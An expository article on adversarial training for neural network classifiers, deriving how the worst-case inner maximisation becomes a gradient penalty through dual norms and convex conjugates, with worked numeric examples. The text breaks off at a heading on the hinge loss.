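# Convex-conjugate reformulations of adversarial robustness objectives for neural networks

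## What is being reformulated, and what is a convex conjugate?

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone makes small changes to its input that are meant to cause errors. Neural networks trained in the ordinary way have very little of it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixels of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a type of network that normally misread about 1% of the digits then misread 89.4%. They also changed how GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labeled a photograph by shifting its pixels by the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image.

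The standard defense is to train the network on the worst change an attacker could make to the input, which requires searching for that change repeatedly during training. A convex-conjugate reformulation replaces the search with a formula. It treats the loss as linear near the input. The convex conjugate, a tool from convex analysis, then gives the worst-case value directly, as a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

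### The worst case as a training objective

Take one training example: an input x (a list of numbers, say pixel values) and its correct label y. A network with weights θ has a loss ℓ(θ; x, y) on this example, a number that is small when the network gives y a high probability. Ordinary training adjusts θ to make the loss small. Now let an adversary add a perturbation δ to x, where δ can be any vector whose size ‖δ‖ is at most a radius ε. These vectors make up the perturbation ball. Robust training looks for weights that keep the loss small even at the adversary's best choice:

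min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ]

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, averaged this over the whole data distribution and called the two halves the inner maximisation and the outer minimisation. Problems of this form are much older (the paper traces them to Wald), and Bungert and Schmitt (2026), in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, still start from essentially the same formula. This formula is attractive because a small value in the bracket guarantees that no perturbation in the ball raises the loss much, including those from attacks that nobody has invented yet. But the guarantee requires the true maximum in the bracket, which is hard to find for a neural network.

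### Why the inner maximisation is hard

A function is concave when its graph never dips below the straight line joining any two of its points. Maximising a concave function over a ball is easy, because moving uphill from any starting point leads to the maximum. A network's loss is not concave in δ. It has many peaks, and moving uphill only finds a nearby one. Robust optimisation, the field that studies such worst cases, has dual methods for losses that are concave or convex in the input. According to *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training* (2021), it has no general framework for losses that are neither, such as those of neural networks.

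A better algorithm is unlikely to fix this. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) proved in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs (units that output max(0, t)), so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every such network unless P = NP. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even estimate the size of the smallest successful perturbation to within a factor of roughly ln n, where n is the number of neurons and the size of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

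*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that checking whether a network's output stays within stated limits over a whole region of inputs is co-NP-complete with ReLUs, so no fast general algorithm exists unless P = NP. The same check takes polynomial time when every unit passes its input through unchanged, because the network is then just a linear function. The difficulty therefore comes from the bends in the activation function.

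These theorems concern worst-case networks. Trained networks may be easier cases, and practical adversarial training relies on the assumption that they are.

Adversarial training looks for an approximate maximum of the loss by following gradients. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to x, which takes one forward pass through the network (to compute the loss) and one backward pass (to differentiate it). The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), due to Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step, δ = ε·sign(g), which moves each pixel by the full ε, up where g is positive and down where it is negative. If the loss were linear in x, no perturbation with entries between −ε and ε could increase it more. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps. Each step moves δ by α·sign(gradient), clips any entry that has left [−ε, ε], and recomputes the gradient at the new point.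 With either attack, the trainer then updates the weights on x + δ as if it were ordinary data, sometimes mixing in the clean example.

FGSM training cut the error of Goodfellow and colleagues' network on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network was tested against the same one-step attack it trained on, so this is little evidence of robustness to stronger attacks. The evidence for PGD is better. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs). They found many maxima, far apart, with nearly the same loss. They conjecture from this that other gradient-based attacks will not find a much higher loss than PGD does. They also concede that all the runs could have missed an isolated and much higher peak, so the loss an attack reaches is only a lower bound on the inner maximum.

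Adversarial training also takes more computation than ordinary training. *SORA* (2026) reports that ordinary training takes one forward and one backward pass per batch of data, FGSM takes two of each, and ten-step PGD takes eleven of each. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) points out that the ten steps cannot run in parallel, even with more hardware, because each step needs the perturbation from the previous one. Its timings imply about 13 seconds per pass through the training data with three PGD steps and about 110 seconds with forty.

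Bungert and Schmitt raise a subtler difficulty, which concerns the outer problem. Taking a maximum can destroy differentiability, so the training objective may have no gradient at some weights. Training code still differentiates the loss at whatever δ the attack returned. Danskin's theorem, the classical result on differentiating a maximum, justifies this only if the worst δ is unique, which Bungert and Schmitt consider too strong an assumption for most real situations.

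A formula for the inner maximum, even an approximate one, would therefore be worth having. Getting one takes a little convex analysis.

### Norms and dual norms

A norm ‖·‖ measures the size of a vector. It is zero only for the zero vector, it scales with the vector (doubling δ doubles ‖δ‖), and it obeys the triangle inequality ‖u + v‖ ≤ ‖u‖ + ‖v‖. The norms that matter most for attacks are ℓ1, the sum of the absolute entries; ℓ2, the Euclidean length; and ℓ∞, the largest absolute entry. FGSM and PGD as described above work in an ℓ∞ ball, where each pixel can change by up to ε independently of the others. In one dimension, all three norms equal |δ|.

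Write ⟨z, δ⟩ for the inner product, the sum of the products zᵢδᵢ. The dual norm of z, written ‖z‖∗, is the largest value of ⟨z, δ⟩ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1. In one dimension that is the largest value of zδ with δ between −1 and 1, which is |z|. Two dimensions show more. Take z = (3, −4):

- With the ℓ∞ ball, the best choice is δ = (1, −1), which gives 7, the ℓ1 norm of z.
- With the ℓ2 ball, it is δ = (0.6, −0.8), which gives 5, the ℓ2 norm.
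- With the ℓ1 ball, the whole budget goes on the larger entry, δ = (0, −1), and the result is 4, the ℓ∞ norm.

The ℓp norm is dual to the ℓq norm whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1 (Habring, 2026, lecture notes, *Convex Optimization*), so ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other and ℓ2 is dual to itself. The definition of the dual norm implies that ⟨z, δ⟩ ≤ ‖z‖∗ ‖δ‖ for every z and δ, which for the ℓp norms is Hölder's inequality.

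### From a constraint to a cost

The indicator of a set C is the function that equals 0 on C and +∞ everywhere else. For the interval [−ε, ε], it is 0 when |δ| ≤ ε and +∞ otherwise. Subtracting the indicator turns a constrained maximisation into an unconstrained one. Maximising F(δ) over δ in C is the same as maximising F(δ) minus the indicator over all δ, because the difference is −∞ for any δ outside C.

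This suggests giving the adversary a penalty h(δ) for each perturbation δ. For a hard ball, the penalty is zero inside the ball and infinite outside. A softer choice is h(δ) = δ²/2, which allows any perturbation but penalizes large ones heavily. Sinha and colleagues train against an adversary with a soft penalty, a multiple of the squared distance.

The support function of a set C, at a vector z, is the largest value of ⟨z, δ⟩ over δ in C. For the interval [−ε, ε], it is ε|z|. The set need not be symmetric. A pixel that is already black can only get brighter, so its interval is [0, ε] and its support function is ε·max(z, 0). When z is negative, the adversary gains nothing by changing that pixel. The dual norm is the support function of a norm's unit ball, and the support function of a ball of radius ε is ε times the dual norm.

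### The convex conjugate

The convex conjugate of h is

h*(z) = max over all δ of { ⟨z, δ⟩ − h(δ) }

The convex conjugate h*(z) is the maximum of ⟨z, δ⟩ − h(δ) over all δ (strictly a supremum, since the maximum may be infinite or never quite reached). If z lists the adversary's gain per unit of change in each coordinate, h*(z) is the largest gain the adversary can achieve after subtracting h(δ). *Convex conjugates, and Marginal duality* (2026), lecture notes from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, develops a geometric interpretation in detail. Among all straight lines of slope z that stay on or below the graph of h, the highest is ⟨z, δ⟩ − h*(z), so −h*(z) is the height of that line at δ = 0.

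Both one-dimensional conjugates can be worked out by hand. For h(δ) = δ²/2, the adversary maximizes zδ − δ²/2. The derivative is z − δ, so the best perturbation is δ = z and the maximum is z²/2, which means h is its own conjugate. With z = 3, for example, the linear term is 9 and the penalty is 4.5, leaving 4.5. The indicator of [−ε, ε] is zero inside the interval and infinite outside it, so the adversary maximizes zδ by choosing δ = ε·sign(z), and the conjugate is ε|z|. More generally, the conjugate of any set's indicator is that set's support function. The same sign appears in FGSM, which solves this second problem one pixel at a time.

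The conjugate of a norm is the indicator of the unit ball of its dual norm, not the dual norm itself. The two are easy to confuse, and *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011) explicitly warns about this mistake. For example, if the adversary's penalty is h(δ) = |δ|, then h*(z) is the supremum of zδ − |δ| over δ. When |z| ≤ 1, this expression is never positive and is 0 at δ = 0, so h*(z) = 0. When |z| > 1, it can be made arbitrarily large, so h*(z) is infinite. Thus h* is the indicator of [−1, 1]. Constraining the norm of δ to at most 1, instead of penalizing it, gives the dual norm.

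Because h*(z) is a maximum over all δ, it is at least as large as the profit at any particular δ. Rearranged, this is the Fenchel–Young inequality:

⟨z, δ⟩ ≤ h(δ) + h*(z), for every z and every δ

Equality holds exactly when δ is one of the adversary's best choices for that z. For a convex h, this means z is a subgradient of h at δ, the slope of a line that touches the graph of h at δ and never rises above it. With the quadratic cost, the inequality becomes zδ ≤ δ²/2 + z²/2, which is equivalent to (z − δ)² ≥ 0, with equality at δ = z. With the indicator of [−ε, ε], it becomes zδ ≤ ε|z| whenever |δ| ≤ ε, with equality at δ = ε·sign(z), or at any allowed δ if z = 0. The inequality therefore bounds the profit from every perturbation without a search, and the equality condition identifies the worst one.

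The Fenchel–Moreau theorem says that conjugating twice gives the original function back, h** = h, if h is convex, closed and finite somewhere. Closed means that the region on and above the graph contains its own boundary. The result can fail if h is not convex or not closed. The TTIC notes give a non-convex example with two valleys, the smaller of (x − 1)² + 1 and (x + 1)² + 1. Conjugating it twice replaces the hump between −1 and 1 with a flat floor at height 1, because no line that stays below the function can reach the hump. A cost that is 0 strictly inside (−ε, ε) and infinite elsewhere is convex but not closed. Its conjugate is still ε|z|, and a second conjugation returns the indicator of the interval with its endpoints included. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) states the result for convex functions and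 leaves out "closed", which makes no difference for balls of the form ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The paper uses the result to work backwards, choosing a desired penalty and conjugating it to find the perturbation cost that produces it.

Only the cost h has to be convex, and the designer of the training method picks it. The network's loss does not appear in any of these definitions.

### Two gradients with respect to the input

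In the reformulation, z is a gradient, and a network has more than one gradient with respect to its input. The input gradient g is the gradient of the loss. It depends on the correct label, and the adversary uses it to choose the direction in which to change the input. A saliency map is the gradient of a class score, which people display as an image to see which pixels the answer depends on.

How closely the input gradient g matches the saliency map depends on what "score" means. Gong and colleagues use the probability p that the network assigns to the correct class. With the usual cross-entropy loss, −log p, the chain rule gives g = −(1/p)∇p, so the input gradient and the saliency map differ only in sign and scale. (Their paper gives the factor as p instead of 1/p. The two factors are nearly equal when p is close to 1, which is roughly the case they go on to assume, but they differ fourfold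 at p = 0.5.) If the score is instead the network's raw output s, before it is converted to a probability, then with two classes g = −(1 − p)(∇s₁ − ∇s₂), where class 1 is the correct one. When p = 0.99, the input gradient is only a hundredth the size of the difference between the two classes' maps, but the saliency map ∇s₁ can still be large, so a penalty that makes g small does not necessarily make this saliency map small.

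The conjugate is defined using a gain ⟨z, δ⟩ that is linear in δ, but the adversary's actual gain in the inner maximisation, ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) with the weights and label held fixed, is not linear. Linearising the loss replaces this gain with its tangent approximation ⟨g, δ⟩, and h*(g) becomes the penalty added to ℓ(x). How useful this is depends on what h*(g) is for a given perturbation ball, which models make ℓ(x) + h*(g) exactly equal to the inner maximum, and how much of the worst-case loss it misses for other models.

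## How does the worst case become a penalty on the gradient?

Replace the loss near x by its tangent, ℓ(x) + ⟨g, δ⟩, and subtract the adversary's cost h(δ). The term ℓ(x) does not depend on δ, so it can move outside the maximum. What remains is the largest value of ⟨g, δ⟩ − h(δ), which is the convex conjugate of h at g. So

max over δ of { ℓ(x) + ⟨g, δ⟩ − h(δ) } = ℓ(x) + h*(g)

Gong and colleagues state this as Proposition 1 of their 2024 paper. The only approximation is the tangent, whose error shrinks with the square of the perturbation's size when the loss is smooth. The later steps are exact for any cost, convex or not.

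Training with the formula minimises the average of ℓ(x) + h*(g) over the data, where h*(g) is a gradient penalty. The penalty is never negative if h is zero for an unchanged input (h(0) = 0), because the adversary can always choose δ = 0. It is also convex in g, but usually not in the weights, since g depends on the weights through the whole network.

### Balls and dual norms

For a hard ball of radius ε, h*(g) is ε‖g‖∗, the radius times the dual norm of the input gradient. This special case is nine years older than the general statement. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived it for every ℓp ball using Lagrange multipliers, which also produce the worst perturbation. The best δ lies on the surface of the ball, and at that point g must be a positive multiple of the gradient of the norm. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, this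 makes |gᵢ| proportional to |δᵢ|^(p−1). Solving for δ gives

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(1/(p−1)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The exponent 1/(p−1) controls how evenly the adversary spreads the change over the pixels:

- At p = 2 the exponent is 1, so δ is the gradient itself, rescaled to length ε. The penalty is ε‖g‖₂.
- As p grows towards ∞ the exponent falls to 0, and every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the full ε. This is FGSM, and the penalty is ε‖g‖₁.
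- As p falls towards 1 the exponent grows without limit, and the whole budget goes to the pixel with the largest gradient. The penalty is ε‖g‖∞. (Lyu and colleagues' final formula for this case drops the sign of the gradient. The pixel has to move down if its gradient is negative.)

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) prove the same result in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* and apply it to attacks with many steps. To first order, each step of size η raises the loss by η times the dual norm of the gradient at the current point. PGD recomputes the linear approximation at every step, while the penalty uses only the one at x.

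Lyu and colleagues preferred p = 2. They objected that the ℓ1 penalty treats some directions of the gradient differently from others, and that the ℓ∞ penalty acts on only one direction. Their experiments slightly favored this choice. A Maxout network (one whose units output the largest of several linear functions) misclassified 0.94% of MNIST's 10,000 test digits after ordinary training, 0.84% when Goodfellow and colleagues trained it with ℓ∞ perturbations, and 0.78% with ℓ2 perturbations. The gap between the two kinds of perturbation is six digits. These error rates are for clean digits, so they are weak evidence about robustness to attacks.

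The dual norm appears because the adversary chooses δ after seeing g. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) contrast this adversary with random noise, whose effects on different pixels mostly cancel. Suppose g has d entries, all of size a. An ℓ∞ adversary raises the linearised loss by εad, while random changes of ±ε typically move it up or down by about εa√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, so the adversary's effect is about 55 times as large.

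### Averaging clean and attacked losses

Many training schemes, including the FGSM training that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, keep the clean example in the loss. With equal weights, the objective is ½ℓ(x) + ½ℓ(x + δ). To first order the attacked half is ½ℓ(x) + ½ε‖g‖∗, so the sum is

ℓ(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖∗

This is Proposition 3 of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. It means that training on the average of the clean and adversarial losses at radius ε has the same first-order objective as purely adversarial training at radius ε/2. For ℓ2 perturbations, they identify the result with double-backpropagation, a regulariser that Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve generalisation.

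Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the equivalence on real networks, which they note earlier work had not done. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, some with an ℓ1 or ℓ2 gradient penalty and some on examples with ℓ∞ or ℓ2 perturbations. For each network they measured the accuracy, the average gradient norm, and how often a PGD attack changed the predicted class. Plotted against ε, the curves for each penalty nearly matched those for its dual attack. Seven-step PGD training also gave similar curves, even though it does not rely on a single linear approximation of the loss. The attacks used to measure vulnerability had a radius of only 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255, so the match is good evidence for small perturbations but weaker evidence for those of the usual size.

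Unexpectedly, they found that the ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties were almost interchangeable once the radii were put on a common scale. If every pixel changes by about ε, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation is about ε√d, so the matching ℓ2 penalty is ε√d‖g‖₂. When all entries of g have size a, this equals εda, the same as the ℓ1 penalty. Real gradients are less even, but in these networks the average ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of g were almost exactly proportional, so reducing one reduced the other. For networks like these, the choice between ℓ1 and ℓ2 matters much less than the strength of the penalty.

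### The worst perturbation is the slope of the penalty

Let δ be the worst perturbation for the gradient g, so that h*(g) = ⟨g, δ⟩ − h(δ). For any other vector z, this δ is still an available choice, so h*(z) is at least ⟨z, δ⟩ − h(δ). Substituting for h(δ) gives

h*(z) ≥ h*(g) + ⟨z − g, δ⟩ for every z

So δ is a subgradient of h* at g. Where h* is differentiable, its gradient is the only possible worst perturbation. In one dimension, the derivative of ε|g| is ε·sign(g), so FGSM, which solves the linearised ℓ∞ problem, computes the slope of the ℓ1 penalty. At g = 0, ε|g| has a kink, and every value from −ε to ε is a subgradient. FGSM usually sets sign(0) = 0, which gives the subgradient 0.

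This relation explains why training on perturbed inputs can replace the penalty. Updating the weights under the penalty requires the gradient of h*(g) with respect to θ. By the chain rule, this equals the gradient of ⟨g, δ⟩ with respect to θ, with δ held fixed at its worst value. Adversarial training also holds δ fixed and differentiates ℓ(θ; x + δ) with respect to θ. To first order, the result is the gradient of ℓ(θ; x) plus the gradient of ⟨g, δ⟩, which is the same as the gradient of the penalized loss ℓ(θ; x) + h*(g).

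Penalizing the gradient directly requires differentiating g, which is already a derivative. Training on x + δ needs only one more ordinary pass through the network, and Lyu and colleagues estimate that finding δ roughly doubles the training time. The perturbed loss also includes some of the curvature that the tangent omits. Although the two methods agree to first order, they can still produce different networks. Gong and colleagues got structured saliency maps from training on perturbed inputs but not from adding the penalty directly.

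With a soft penalty h(δ) on the perturbation, ℓ(x + δ) overstates the objective because it does not subtract h(δ). The weight update is unaffected, since h(δ) does not depend on θ once δ is fixed.

### Hard limits and quadratic costs

Suppose the adversary can make any perturbation but pays ‖δ‖²/(4c) for it, where c is a positive constant. Among perturbations of length t, the best one gains t‖g‖∗, so the profit is t‖g‖∗ − t²/(4c). This is largest at t = 2c‖g‖∗, where it equals

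h*(g) = c‖g‖∗²

A hard ball gives a penalty proportional to the dual norm of the gradient g, and a quadratic cost gives one proportional to its square. With ε = c = 0.1, both penalties are 0.1 when the dual norm is 1. When it is 10, the hard ball gives 1 and the quadratic cost gives 10. When it is 0.1, they give 0.01 and 0.001. The squared penalty therefore falls mostly on the examples with the steepest loss and has little effect on the flat ones.

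The worst perturbation always has length ε for the ball (unless g is zero), but its length for the quadratic cost is 2c‖g‖∗, which grows with the gradient. In the steepest of these cases the length is 2, far too large for pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. The quadratic cost therefore uses the linear approximation furthest from x when the loss is steepest there.

Unlike the squared ℓ2 penalty, the ℓ1 penalty also has a kink at zero. Its slope with respect to a gradient entry stays at ε however small the entry becomes, which can push the entry all the way to zero, whereas the slope of the squared penalty shrinks with the entry. This is why Gong and colleagues associate ℓ∞ training with sparse saliency maps.

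A cost proportional to the norm itself gives a different penalty. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) uses the cost λ‖δ‖∞ to design attacks. In training, this cost would impose a strict limit on the gradient, ‖g‖₁ ≤ λ, because the conjugate of a norm is an indicator. Capping the perturbation at ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε makes the penalty finite. An adversary who moves by t gains t‖g‖₁ at a cost of λt, so the best choice is either no movement or the full ε. The penalty is therefore ε·max(‖g‖₁ − λ, 0), which is zero for gradients with an ℓ1 norm below λ.

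### Groups, sums and weights

Gong and colleagues run the derivation backwards, from the penalty to the cost. Besides the ℓ1 penalty, they work out three others.

Suppose the pixels are split into non-overlapping groups, such as square patches, and the adversary can change each group by an ℓ2 length of at most ε. Each group has its own limit, so the adversary solves a separate ℓ2 problem in each one. The worst change to a group is its part of g rescaled to length ε, and the penalty is ε times the sum of the groups' ℓ2 norms. This penalty tends to make the gradient zero on whole patches instead of single pixels. It becomes the ℓ1 penalty when each pixel is its own group, and the ℓ2 penalty when all the pixels are in one group.

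The groups can also have different weights, as in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025), which trains neural networks to choose trades that offset financial risk. The paper measures each group of inputs by its largest absolute entry, multiplies this by a weight λᵢ, and combines the groups with a p-norm. In the dual norm, the largest entry becomes the sum of absolute entries, each weight λᵢ becomes 1/λᵢ, and p becomes q. Inputs that are harder for the adversary to change therefore count for less in the penalty.

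The elastic net penalty adds an ℓ1 term and a squared ℓ2 term, ε₁‖g‖₁ + ε₂‖g‖₂². A sum of penalties corresponds to the infimal convolution of their costs h₁ and h₂, which is the smallest value of h₁(u) + h₂(v) over all ways to split δ into u + v. The adversary therefore maximises ⟨g, u⟩ − h₁(u) + ⟨g, v⟩ − h₂(v). Nothing links u to v, so the adversary can maximise the two halves separately, and the result is h₁*(g) + h₂*(g). The worst perturbation is the sum of the u and v that maximise each half.

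For the elastic net, h₁ is free for changes up to ε₁ per pixel and h₂ is v²/(4ε₂) per pixel. The cheapest split uses the free allowance first and pays only for the excess. The cost of changing one pixel by δᵢ is therefore

0 if |δᵢ| ≤ ε₁, and (|δᵢ| − ε₁)²/(4ε₂) if |δᵢ| > ε₁

The cost function h(δ) is flat in the middle and curves upwards on both sides. The worst perturbation is ε₁·sign(g) + 2ε₂g, the FGSM step plus a multiple of the gradient. Unlike a hard limit, h has a derivative everywhere, which makes it easier to search for δ by repeated gradient steps on ℓ(x + δ) − h(δ), as Gong and colleagues do in the iterative version of their method.

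If the adversary must keep δ within ±ε and also has δ²/(4c) subtracted from its gain, the penalty is the Huber function of g. It equals cg² while |g| ≤ ε/(2c) and ε|g| − ε²/(4c) beyond that. This is not the sum of ε|g| and cg², the penalties that the two restrictions produce separately, and it is no larger than either.

With weighted squares, each pixel has a positive weight wᵢ, and changing it by δᵢ subtracts δᵢ²/(4εwᵢ) from the adversary's objective. The resulting gradient penalty is ε·Σwᵢgᵢ², and the worst change is δᵢ = 2εwᵢgᵢ. Here ε is the penalty's strength, no longer a radius. Gong and colleagues use the weights to align saliency maps with where human experts look. They give large weights to pixels the experts ignored, so the penalty pushes the gradients there towards zero.

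Their experiments go further than this derivation allows. Positive weights can shrink the gradient at unimportant pixels but never enlarge it at important ones, so the researchers gave the most important pixels negative weights. With a negative weight, the cost falls without limit as δᵢ grows, so the adversary's maximum is infinite and the conjugate no longer describes the training. The update to the network's weights still makes sense to first order, because it follows the gradient of ε·Σwᵢgᵢ², but this term now rewards large gradients at the important pixels and no longer protects against a worst case. The researchers also divided g by its ℓ2 norm for stability. With equal positive weights, this makes the step the same as for an ℓ2 ball, so the penalty is on the norm of the gradient instead of its square.

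### A four-component example

Take an input with four pixels and the input gradient g = (3, −1, 0, 0.5). The balls have radius 0.1, and the groups are the first two pixels and the last two.

| Limit or cost | Worst δ | Penalty h*(g) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ ball | (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.1) | 0.45 |
| ℓ2 ball | (0.094, −0.031, 0, 0.016) | 0.320 |
| ℓ1 ball | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.30 |
| ℓ2 limit on each pair | (0.095, −0.032, 0, 0.1) | 0.366 |
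| Elastic net, ε₁ = 0.1, ε₂ = 0.01 | (0.16, −0.12, 0, 0.11) | 0.5525 |
| Weighted squares, ε = 0.01, w = (0.1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.006, −0.02, 0, 0.01) | 0.0215 |

In the ℓ∞ and elastic-net rows, the third entry could be anything between −0.1 and 0.1 without changing the result, because the gradient there is zero and changes of that size carry no penalty.

The ℓ1 ball fits inside the ℓ2 ball, which fits inside the set with separate limits for each pair, which fits inside the ℓ∞ ball. A larger set can only raise the maximum, so the four penalties follow the same order. Grouping also changes how far the fourth pixel moves. Under the ℓ2 ball, it shares a budget with the first pixel, whose gradient is six times as large, so it moves by only 0.016. When its pair has a separate budget, it moves by the full 0.1.

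In the elastic-net row, the perturbation raises the linearised loss by 3 × 0.16 + 1 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.655. In the three pixels, the perturbation exceeds 0.1 by 0.06, 0.02 and 0.01. The adversary's objective subtracts 25 times the sum of the squared excesses, which is 25 × (0.0036 + 0.0004 + 0.0001) = 0.1025, leaving 0.5525. The penalty formula gives the same value, 0.1 × 4.5 + 0.01 × 10.25.

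In the last row, the first pixel moves less than a third as far as the second because its weight is small, even though its gradient is three times as large.

### The legal pixel range

All of these perturbations assume that a pixel's value can move in either direction, but it can't go below black or above white. The penalties that Lyu, Simon-Gabriel, Gong and their colleagues derive don't account for this limit, so the penalties include changes that no adversary can make to a real image.

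For an ℓ∞ ball the correction is simple. Pixel i can change by any amount between lᵢ = max(−ε, −xᵢ) and uᵢ = min(ε, 1 − xᵢ). The set of allowed perturbations is still a box, though no longer centred on zero, and its support function is

Σ max(lᵢgᵢ, uᵢgᵢ)

Each |gᵢ| now multiplies the distance that pixel i can move in the direction that increases the loss, up to ε. Suppose the pixel values in the example are x = (0.95, 0.5, 0.2, 1). The first pixel can rise by only 0.05, and the last cannot rise at all. The worst perturbation becomes (0.05, −0.1, 0, 0), and the penalty falls from 0.45 to 0.25. Clipping the FGSM perturbation to the legal range gives the same result, because an ℓ∞ ball limits each pixel separately.

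When the pixels share a budget, clipping afterwards can miss the worst legal perturbation. The worst ℓ2 perturbation in the table, clipped to the legal range, becomes (0.05, −0.031, 0, 0) and raises the linearised loss by 0.181. But clipping leaves part of the budget unused, and the adversary can use it to change the second pixel further. The worst legal perturbation is (0.05, −0.087, 0, 0), which raises the linearised loss by 0.237. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) observes that the main attacks of the time handled the pixel range by clipping. It instead includes the range as a constraint in the linearised problem and searches for the smallest legal perturbation that changes the predicted class.

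The ℓ1 ball needs the largest correction. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, note that its usual radius on images is about 12, compared with 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. The uncorrected solution moves a single pixel value by 12, although no value can change by more than 1. They prove that the true solution is greedy. It pushes pixels to the end of their legal range in decreasing order of |gᵢ| until the budget runs out. In the example, with a radius of 0.1, the first two pixels use 0.05 each, so the penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. For images with random pixel values, Croce and Hein calculate that the number of values changed is typically more than twice the radius, so more than 24 at a radius of 12.

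They also found that a similar shortcut had weakened existing attacks. Earlier ℓ1 versions of PGD projected each step onto the ball and then clipped it to the pixel range, which put some legal perturbations out of reach. Projecting directly onto the set of legal perturbations gave a higher loss and a lower robust accuracy in almost every comparison. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) keeps the ℓ1 budget and also caps the change to any one pixel at c, so the change to pixel i must lie between max(−c, −xᵢ) and min(c, 1 − xᵢ). The greedy rule still gives the linearised worst case within these tighter limits. At c = 1 the cap has no effect. If c is small enough that every pixel can reach its limit within the budget, the penalty is the clipped ℓ∞ penalty at radius c.

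Infimal convolution gives a general formula for all of these corrections. When δ must lie in both the ball and the legal range, the penalty is the smallest value of ε‖a‖∗ plus the support function of the legal range at b, over all ways of splitting the gradient into g = a + b. Setting a = g and b = 0 gives ε‖g‖∗, so the corrected penalty can never be larger than the uncorrected one. For the ℓ1 ball in the example, the best split is a = (1, −1, 0, 0.5) and b = (2, 0, 0, 0). The ball contributes 0.1 × 1 and the legal range contributes 0.05 × 2, for a total of 0.20, as before.

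## For which models does the penalty equal the worst case?

The tangent is exact when the loss is linear in the input, but almost no useful loss is. The worst case can still have a closed form if the model is linear, even if the loss is not, because the loss then depends on the input only through a single number.

Take a linear classifier with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. It computes ⟨w, x⟩ + b and predicts the sign. Its margin, m = y(⟨w, x⟩ + b), is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the classifier's confidence. Most classification losses are a decreasing function φ of the margin. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y⟨w, δ⟩, and by the definition of the dual norm the largest possible drop is ε‖w‖∗. The lowest margin gives the highest loss, so

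max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of φ(m + y⟨w, δ⟩) = φ(m − ε‖w‖∗)

This reformulation is exact for every norm, even if φ isn't convex. However, the dual norm is inside the loss, whereas the gradient penalty is added outside it. The input gradient is φ′(m)·y·w, so linearising gives φ(m) + ε|φ′(m)|·‖w‖∗.

The penalized loss and the worst-case loss differ noticeably for the logistic loss, φ(m) = ln(1 + e^(−m)). With a margin of 2 and ε‖w‖∗ = 1, the clean loss is 0.127. The attack lowers the margin to 1, where the loss is 0.313. The slope at m = 2 is −0.119, so the penalty adds 0.119 and the penalized loss is 0.246. The penalty therefore accounts for 64% of the true increase.

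Because the logistic loss is convex, its tangent never rises above it, so the penalty can underestimate the worst case but never overestimate it. Let s = ε‖w‖∗. At a margin of −5 with s = 1, the loss is almost straight, and the penalty (0.993) nearly matches the true increase (0.996). At large positive margins the loss is approximately e^(−m), and the penalty is about s/(eˢ − 1) of the true increase, or 58% for s = 1 and 16% for s = 3. The penalty is therefore least accurate on examples that the model classifies correctly and confidently but whose loss a strong attack could still increase.

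Goodfellow and colleagues wrote out the logistic case for ℓ∞ attacks in 2014. They pointed out that a penalty inside the loss, unlike an ordinary ℓ1 penalty on the weights, can disappear as the model becomes confident.

The exact formula removes the inner search, but training can still be hard. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, studied gradient descent on this ℓ∞ logistic objective for data that some linear classifier separates even under attack. For any constant step size, the direction of w converges to the one with the largest worst-case margin, but the error shrinks only like ln ln t / ln t after t steps. They also prove that for any radius and any number of steps, there is a dataset on which the loss after that many steps is still a fixed distance above its minimum.

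### The hinge loss and support vector machines

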